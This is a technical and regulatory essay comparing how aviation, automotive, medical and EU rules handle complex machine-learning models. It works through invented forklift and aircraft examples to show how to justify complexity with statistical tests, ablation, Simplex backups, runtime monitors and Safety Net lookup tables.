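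The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA would rather have developers set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error, the confidence in an output and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A developer can measure all of these without defending the choice of architecture. Complexity would still affect how hard the evidence is to produce, because a limit on how fast the output can change is much harder to prove for a deep network, but developers would have no separate duty to justify it.

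### The American approach

The FAA and the company proposing a system agree case by case on what evidence will be enough, and they record this in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It gave the FAA an overview of the network's architecture, its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. In the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company had to describe its system but did not have to show that a simpler model would have failed.

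Collins chose a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The network was faster but harder to interpret, so developers could not have applied a rule to prefer "the simpler design" without a definition of "simpler". The function was at level D and a pilot made every decision, so the case is a weak precedent for a network that controls an aircraft.

In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA wants AI to meet strong assurance standards and preferably to improve on what current systems can do. It expects people to be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions. The "or" lets an applicant offer human oversight where nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

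*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an FAA-sponsored research report on work that ended in September 2024, calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its recommendations are not binding. The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors a system as it operates and takes over when necessary.

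The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) defines complex functions as software that learns its behaviour rather than having it pre-programmed. The definition does not depend on size, so a learned list of three rules would count as complex and a hand-programmed table with 120 million entries would not.

The advisory warns that complex functions typically do not meet all of the Air Force's expectations for verifying software. It recommends that offices responsible for new aircraft consult the service's airworthiness experts early, and says they may need special architectures and tailored criteria. These recommendations are not binding, and they do not include trying a conventional design first.

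### Cars, spacecraft, reactors and medical devices

Carmakers often assess their suppliers with Automotive SPICE, a framework of good development practice that a contract can make binding. Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.2 Machine Learning Architecture*, a page from an open-source project for car software, sets out the part about architecture. Developers have to evaluate the elements of the architecture against defined criteria, set ranges for the hyperparameters and targets for resource use, and trace the elements to requirements. Evaluating the architecture demands more than describing it, but a company could choose whether to include ease of verification among its criteria or consider only speed and accuracy.

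ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles, dates from December 2024 and includes a clause on selecting AI technologies and architectural measures. It is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, comes closer to requiring developers to give reasons for their choices. Developers keep a log that records and justifies the main decisions they made while creating the model. Related York guidance, *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, treats model selection as a separate step in which developers decide a model's type, variant and structure before training sets its parameters. An assessor can therefore ask about the structure separately from the training. AMLAS is also voluntary, although the committee behind ED-324 drew on it.

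ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements, sorts technologies by how well engineers can assure them. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, but no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A short rule list would probably belong in class I and a large language model controlling a chemical plant in class III. The classes depend on the available methods rather than the number of parameters, so a design can change class when verifiers improve, as they have for ACAS Xu.

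The European standards body ECSS (2024) has a machine learning handbook for space engineers that illustrates, among other things, a "safety cage" that runs in parallel with other processes and separates normal operation from warning and catastrophic states. In their joint 2024 principles, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States also put much of their emphasis on the surrounding system. They stress the consequences of an AI component failing and how the rest of the plant would respond. Both documents are guidance, and neither sets a maximum network size.

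NASA's software handbook is one of the few texts that deal with connections, but it covers only those between components. NASA asks developers to divide AI systems into loosely coupled modules so that they can isolate each part and easily replace one model with another. A single module could still contain a network with millions of internal connections.

In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators issued ten principles of good machine-learning practice for medical devices. One is that a model's design should suit the available data and the intended use, and should help control known risks such as overfitting. A very large network trained on data from 200 patients would be hard to reconcile with that principle. The principles are not law, and they do not include trying a simpler model first.

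### General law

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the clearest guidance on when an organisation may use a black box. It wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The regulator advises these organisations to favour interpretable methods where these suit the task. Before using a black box, they should consider its possible effects and risks, make sure they have the skills and resources to run it responsibly, and add tools that can explain its results well enough for the setting. They should also record this reasoning.

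This guidance comes closest to covering all four duties, since an organisation can hardly favour interpretable methods without considering whether one would work. The Commissioner enforces the data protection law on which the guidance is based, though the guidance itself isn't law. It covers only personal data, so it would apply to a hospital's model for predicting which patients need intensive care, but not to a network that steers an aircraft away from a mountain.

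The EU's AI Act is legally binding and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as critical infrastructure, where failures could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) explains that these duties apply throughout a system's life and include risk management, data quality and documentation.

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, along with the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must also record any trade-offs it made between technical solutions to comply with the Act. This last requirement is probably the most relevant to a complex model, because the Act requires both accuracy and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. A provider who gave up some transparency for accuracy would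 have to document that decision.

The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. An authority could argue that a simpler design would have reduced a particular risk, and ask why the provider rejected it. The provider would then in effect have to compare the two designs, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this, and the strength of the argument would depend on the case.

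Developers do not have to meet these duties yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act applies to civil aviation indirectly, through changes to EU aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly to add the high-risk requirements to its own specifications.

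### Layers, connections and parameter counts

The texts above only partly require developers to justify architectural details such as each layer type, the number of parameters or every skip connection. EASA's LM-02 names activation functions, and Automotive SPICE calls for an evaluation of architectural elements.

The closest legal requirement is in Annex XI of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models such as large language models. Providers must document the model's architecture and number of parameters, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but older models have more time to comply and many open-source ones are exempt.

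A provider could probably satisfy Annex XI by explaining why it chose a mixture of experts and roughly how it settled on the size. The Act does not require it to explain why the model has 60 layers rather than 50, or whether half the parameters would have been enough. These duties are also not specific to safety-critical uses, so the provider of a language model has to report its parameter count whether people use the model for writing or to help run a power station.

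| Text | Describe | Give reasons | Compare with simpler models | Use the simpler one | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Yes | Partly | Partly, between model families | Allowed | Only if EASA applies it to a project |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Yes | No | No | No | For that project |
| USAF advisory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Automotive SPICE | Yes | Partly, through evaluation | No | No | By contract |
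| AMLAS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medical-device principles | No | Partly: design must suit the data | No | No | No |
| UK Information Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Implied | Encouraged | Guidance on a binding law |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, including trade-offs | No, but risk duties may lead to it | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with parameter count | Yes | No | No | Since August 2025 |

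In 2025, the National Academies found that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods. For the choice of architecture, the main gap is in testing methods.

### Could a preference for simplicity keep out safer systems?

Critics of stricter rules can point out that some complex systems would prevent deaths. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If a regulator required a readable model for spotting obstacles on a runway, and no readable model could do it, pilots would have no automatic warning, and the fair comparison would be between the complex model and that outcome.

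None of the texts in the table would force that result. EASA allows a simpler model only if it meets the performance requirements, and the UK guidance does not rule out black boxes. The more realistic danger is that regulators and developers set the requirements too low. Suppose a model must detect 95% of obstacles, and a simple model detects 95.5% while a complex one detects 98%. Both pass, so EASA would let the developer choose the simple one. Over 10,000 obstacles, the simple model would miss 450 and the complex one 200. Preferring simplicity is much safer when the requirement is based on the best performance developers can achieve than when it is based on the lowest a regulator will tolerate.

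Removing every preference for simple models would do little about some other barriers to new systems. EASA's limit on assurance levels excludes every learned model, even a small and well-verified one, from the most critical functions. The agency has also noticed that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards systems based on written knowledge, though no rule requires this. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American approvals could delay useful technology or make it too expensive. Their employers would benefit from easier approval, but preparing two sets of evidence does add cost.

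The objection also depends on the complex model being safer. Its advantage may exist only on historical data, as it could have in the pneumonia case, where a false pattern about asthma improved the measured accuracy. A duty to compare would help settle this, because developers would have to run both models on the same cases and examine where they differ. This would take some time but would not ban either model. If the complex model proved clearly better, the developer would have stronger evidence for using it. A duty to use the simpler model would be harder to defend, because regulators would first have to decide how much performance a developer should give up for a design that people can read, and the right amount differs between a credit score and a collision warning.

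## How can a complex model be justified when no simpler one will do?

To justify a complex model, a developer has to show that simpler models fall short and that the complex one is safe enough. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. The argument can follow five steps:

1. Fix the safety requirement before training any model.
2. Test candidates from the simplest upwards, with the same tuning effort for each.
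3. Show on new test data that the simpler candidates miss the requirement and the complex one meets it.
4. Remove any part of the complex model that adds nothing.
5. State what remains unknown, and limit the harm it could do.

The decision log in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) covers much of the record-keeping needed to justify a complex model. AMLAS also starts from the safety requirements and keeps the final verification data away from the development team. In one sample log entry, the developers penalise the number of neurons to get the simplest model that meets the requirements. AMLAS doesn't include an instruction to try an interpretable model first, so the second step goes further.

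A developer has to set the requirement before seeing the results, because a requirement set afterwards can make almost any model look necessary. If a simple model errs 2.0% of the time and a complex one 1.2%, a limit of 1.5% rules out the simple model, while a limit of 2.5% allows both. The developer should base the limit on the harm that errors would cause and specify which errors count.

Equal tuning is harder to define. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, note that there is no clear consensus on how to tune a model's settings, and that the options range from software defaults to automated search. A developer could give a favourite model a week of automated search and leave the other on the defaults. Allowing each candidate 200 trial settings would be fairer, although large models have more settings to try. If the effort has to be unequal, the simple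 model should get more of it, because the developer is claiming the simple model fails.

### An invented example

Suppose a factory wants a system that warns forklift drivers of people in their path. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The system must miss no more than 1.5% of people in the tested conditions, and the developers must show this with 95% confidence. They test a simple model and a complex one on the same 10,000 new scenes, each containing one person.

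| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 200 | 120 |
| Measured error rate | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Upper 95% bound on the true rate | about 2.25% | about 1.40% |

The bounds come from the binomial distribution, which is more precise here than Hoeffding's formula. The complex model meets the requirement. The developers have not shown that the simple model meets it, but this is weaker than showing that it fails. To show that it fails, they need a lower bound on its miss rate. That bound is about 1.8%, which is above the limit, so the simple model fails the requirement. If it had missed 20 people in 1,000 scenes, its measured rate would be the same, but the lower bound would be only 1.3% and the developers would have to run more tests.

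They should also compare the models scene by scene. Suppose both models miss the same 90 people, the simple model alone misses another 110, and the complex model alone misses another 30. Only these 140 disagreements show which model is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split as uneven as 110 to 30 would be less than one in a billion. Pairing the results also makes the estimate more precise, because the difference of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.12 points, compared with 0.18 if the developers had tested each model on different scenes.

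The 30 people that only the complex model missed deserve a close look. If most of them were crouching near the wheels, the complex model could be more dangerous despite its lower error rate.

### The one-standard-error rule

Sometimes several candidates meet the requirement, and their scores are so close that chance could explain the order. The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Breiman and colleagues proposed it for choosing the size of a decision tree. Developers usually apply it with k-fold sampling, also called cross-validation. If they hold out K parts of the data in turn, the standard error of the average error is

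SE = standard deviation of the K errors / √K

Suppose the most accurate network has 200 neurons per layer, and its errors on five parts are 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 1.4%. The average is 1.2%, and the standard error is about 0.07 points, so the rule accepts any model with an average error of up to 1.27%. If networks with 100 and 50 neurons per layer average 1.25% and 1.35%, the rule selects the one with 100.

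The rule can greatly simplify a model. In *MinLinMo*, a study of small linear models, the rule cut the number of inputs for predicting adults' age from chemical marks on DNA from 1,235 to 421, with a negligible loss of accuracy. But its statistical basis is weak. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) found that the estimated standard error could be 50% to 100% too high or too low, partly because the K training sets overlap. In simulations, the rule was usually better at identifying which inputs mattered but often made predictions worse.

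The original rule also does not account for all the candidates using the same data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a study of nuclear data, used a modified version that does. The original rule had selected models with far too few resonances (peaks in the data), while the modified one came close to the true number. The threshold of one standard error is only a convention, and a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to about 1.6 standard errors, according to *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025).

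A bigger problem for safety-critical models is that the rule is more lenient with less test data. With 10,000 test scenes, the complex forklift model has a standard error of 0.11 points, so the limit is 1.31% and the rule rejects the simple model. With 100 scenes and the same error rates, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the limit is 2.3% and the rule selects the simple model. Developers should therefore apply the rule only to models that have already met the safety requirement.

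### Removing parts that add nothing

In an ablation test, developers remove one part of a model, retrain the model and measure what changes. The part might be a layer, half the neurons, an attention mechanism or one of the inputs. If the smaller model still meets the requirement and a paired comparison shows no meaningful loss, the part is not justified. It makes sense to start with the parts that hinder assurance most, such as layer normalisation if the developers plan a formal proof.

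Two parts of a model can each make up for the loss of the other, as inputs in a proved explanation can, so developers need to remove parts one after another and test the reduced model each time. They should run these tests on development data and keep the final test data for the finished model.

The average error rate can also obscure how much a part helps in rare but dangerous situations. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 scenes show someone lying on the floor, and an extra layer reduces the misses among them from 20 to 10. Removing the layer raises the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but it doubles the misses in a situation where a forklift could easily kill someone.

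Ablation can show that a complex model has no needless parts, but not that a different, simpler kind of model would have failed. Developers therefore also have to test candidate models, starting with the simplest.

### Use outside the tested conditions

Suppose 5% of the forklifts' work takes place in conditions that the tests did not cover, such as fog near a cold store. The 10,000 scenes provide no evidence about these conditions. The developers can analyse the simple model, however, and they establish that it misses at most 10% of people there. If the complex model misses a share u, its overall bound is lower than the simple model's only if

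0.95 × 1.40% + 0.05 × u < 0.95 × 2.25% + 0.05 × 10%

The right-hand side is about 2.64%, so u has to stay below about 26%. Without a limit on u, the developers must allow for the possibility that the complex model misses everyone, which raises its overall bound to 6.3%. The complex model would then be the worse choice, even though it clearly did better in testing.

The result depends heavily on how often the forklifts work in untested conditions.

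| Share of use outside the tested conditions | Highest acceptable error for the complex model there |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 13% |

The 5% therefore needs its own evidence, such as logs from the factory. Burton and Herd draw on an old distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. If the 5% is a guess, the developers are deciding under uncertainty, even though the calculation looks precise. Burton and Herd describe a separate confidence argument for each important claim, which gives the grounds for believing it, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are too small to matter. For the forklifts, those doubts would include whether the logs cover a whole year and whether the analysis of the simple model considered every kind of fog.

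### Simplex architectures

The surrounding system can supply the missing limit on u. Suppose a monitor detects unfamiliar scenes and passes them to the simple model. If it catches a share d of them, and the complex model fails on all the rest, the error rate in untested conditions is

d × 10% + (1 − d) × 100%

This stays below 26% if d is above about 82%. The developers then have to test the monitor, which is a much narrower task than predicting how the complex model behaves in fog.

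This arrangement is a form of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not do the same job as the main controller. It may only have to bring a vehicle to a stop, so it can be much simpler.

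Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. The first keeps a pendulum balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. The main controller is a neural network with 769 parameters, and the backup is a weighted sum of four measurements. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculates an instability index, which is below 1 wherever the backup can be relied on to restore balance. A simplified index with invented numbers might be

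index = (tilt / 10)² + (speed / 50)²

where the tilt is in degrees and the speed in degrees per second. At a tilt of 6 and a speed of 40, the index is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the backup takes over. In the real system, the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

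The protection has a gap, because one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. The researchers left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their safe region was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated states along the edge of the safe region, varying the model of the pendulum by 5%, and the backup recovered the pendulum every time, which is good evidence of safety but not a proof.

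The second system is a rover that drives down a corridor. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers it using three distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR). As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, then stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the safe controller cut the excess speed near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

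The case for the rover's side limits was less convincing. Nesti and colleagues kept the limits small because larger ones would have caused too many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network's last layer caps speed at 1 metre a second. But the simulated attack removed that cap, so their safety argument relied partly on a component they were not supposed to trust.

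Both experiments show that switching can work on real machines, but not that a network was necessary. The researchers say the pendulum did not strictly need one. The safeguards also added complexity. Each machine ran two isolated operating systems on one board, and the rover's safe half needed two processor cores and its own copy of Linux.

The backup also limits how much use the main controller gets, because the monitor will interrupt it often if engineers can prove recovery only from a small region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem by keeping several backup controllers and working out the safe region for the current context as the system runs.

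### What monitors and limits fail to catch

A pendulum's state consists of four numbers, but a perception system can fail without any measurement looking wrong. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design for cars, in which a conventional LiDAR program checks for obstacles that the learned detector has missed. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

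k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.02 and 0.1 metres, it would be sure to find a half-metre-high box at 20 metres but not at 30, so the car would have to drive slowly enough to stop within 20 metres. The program establishes only that something is there, not what it is, and its only response is a full stop. In the new design, it first tells the learned system which limits the plan has broken and asks for another plan. It overrides the learned system only if the second plan also fails the check.

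An input monitor looks for unfamiliar data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one common method, in which a second network learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. But unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that best catches errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers make mistakes even on their own training data, which this kind of monitor would accept as familiar. The paper therefore judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

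Different limits on a model's outputs miss different errors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines a method that enlarges the box a detector draws around each object, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. This protects against badly placed boxes but not against missed objects, which have no box to enlarge. The paper also describes systems that substitute a worst-case value when the model reports high uncertainty. These systems fail when the model is wrong but reports low uncertainty.

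| Safeguard | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Whether the input resembles familiar data | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Uncertainty threshold | Whether the model reports doubt | Confident errors |
| Switch to a backup controller | Whether the backup can still recover | A harmful command between two checks |
| Independent obstacle detector | Whether something is in the way | Low or distant obstacles, and what they are |
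| Output limit | Whether a command is within an agreed range | A permitted command that is wrong for the situation |

Most of these checks also concern immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these checks rarely test whether the vehicle can still complete its task. A vehicle could avoid every obstacle and still use up the energy it needs to reach a safe place.

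### Testing the monitor

A monitor would defeat its purpose if it were less trustworthy than the complex model it guards. Fenn and colleagues hold that engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher level than the model. This is difficult when the monitor is itself a neural network, as many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are. For the most critical aircraft functions, engineers would also have to show that the monitor correctly detects every dangerous failure of the model in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for machine learning.

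The forklift monitor has an easier target, since it only has to catch 82% of unfamiliar scenes. If it catches 90 out of 100 independent unfamiliar scenes, the lower 95% bound on its detection rate is about 84%, which is enough. But the developers can only collect the kinds of unfamiliar scene they have thought of, and these may not include a spill of reflective paint.

False alarms matter too, because each one sends an ordinary scene to the less accurate model. If the monitor sent that model a random 12% of ordinary scenes, the bound on the error rate in tested conditions would rise from 1.40% to the 1.5% limit. The developers therefore need to test the complete system, including the switching between models.

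Even then, an error rate of 1.4% is far too high for many uses. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee on the subject, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that 95% to 97% accuracy may satisfy machine-learning researchers, but engineers want one error in a billion from a safety-critical system. No choice of model closes that gap for the forklifts, so the factory would also need low speed limits and barriers between people and vehicles.

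### Safety Nets

If engineers know the right answer for every possible input, they can list all the network's errors in advance, which is better than using a monitor. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. HCAS issues advisories to turn, and VCAS issues advisories to climb or descend. Both start from tables that give the best advisory at every point on a grid of situations.

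The researchers trained the networks on all the grid points and then ran them on the same points. Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, they stored the right one in a lookup table. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the table. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's. The researchers needed no separate test data because the system only runs the networks on grid points.

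A poor network is therefore as safe as a good one on the grid, but it needs a larger table. The researchers compared 120 designs to find the smallest combination, and trained each one five times:

| Design choice | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU | ReLU |
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Neurons per layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 | About 50 to 100 |
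| Training target | Scores of all advisories, or only the best advisory | Only the best advisory |

LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, often does better than ReLU on other tasks. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the sharp boundaries between advisories, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. The training target made the largest difference. Learning only which advisory is best, a method known as one-hot encoding, shrank the typical lookup table by a factor of at least ten, particularly for small networks. Widening the layers beyond 100 neurons brought little improvement and made the results vary more between training runs. Networks with seven layers did worse than those with three to five. The comparison works much like an ablation test and gives a developer good reason to reject the larger designs.

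The final systems had the following sizes (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 neurons | 5 of 100 neurons |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

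Each advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs one per second. The VCAS lookup tables take up most of the space because they hold about 800,000 corrections at roughly 280 bytes each. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

They compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. A fairer comparison is with a plain table that stores the best advisory at each HCAS or VCAS grid point. At one byte per point, this table would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the Safety Nets need, and it would give the same advisories. By the procedure in this section, a developer should therefore choose the plain table for these two systems, at least until someone builds the compact format.

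The case for a network is stronger at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system that now has 53,792. A plain table for one part would take 1.2 gigabytes, while recent flight computers have about 512 megabytes of memory. But if a network still got 0.35% of the points wrong, its lookup table would hold about 4 million corrections. At 21 bytes each (five inputs and an advisory), that is nearly 90 megabytes for one part and 3.5 gigabytes for 40 of them, and nobody has yet shown that a full-scale Safety Net would fit in a flight computer's memory.

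### Where the guarantee stops

The advisories are guaranteed to be correct only at the grid points. In HCAS, the grid points for the other aircraft's bearing are 9 degrees apart, so the system treats an aircraft 4 degrees to one side as straight ahead. At a distance of 21,000 feet, this rounding misplaces the aircraft by about 1,500 feet, and the advisory may be wrong for its true position. The original systems reduced this problem by interpolating between the scores at neighbouring grid points, but a Safety Net that stores only the best advisory has no scores to interpolate.

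An earlier Safety Net by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) used verifiers to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout small boxes of continuous situations. This is a stronger guarantee than checking every point on a grid, but they checked only 304,000 boxes, with the speeds of both aircraft fixed and no time left before the closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave full coverage of continuous situations to future work. They argue that their exhaustive check satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds because the gap between measured and true error is zero. That is correct for the grid, but EASA would have to accept that the grid adequately describes real flight.

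The method does not work for camera images, because even small ones have far too many possible versions to list. Engineers also cannot calculate the right answer for each version because, as Burton and Herd point out, a concept such as "pedestrian" does not exist at the level of pixel values. Rounding to a coarser grid doesn't help, because it could erase a distant person, who may occupy only a few pixels.
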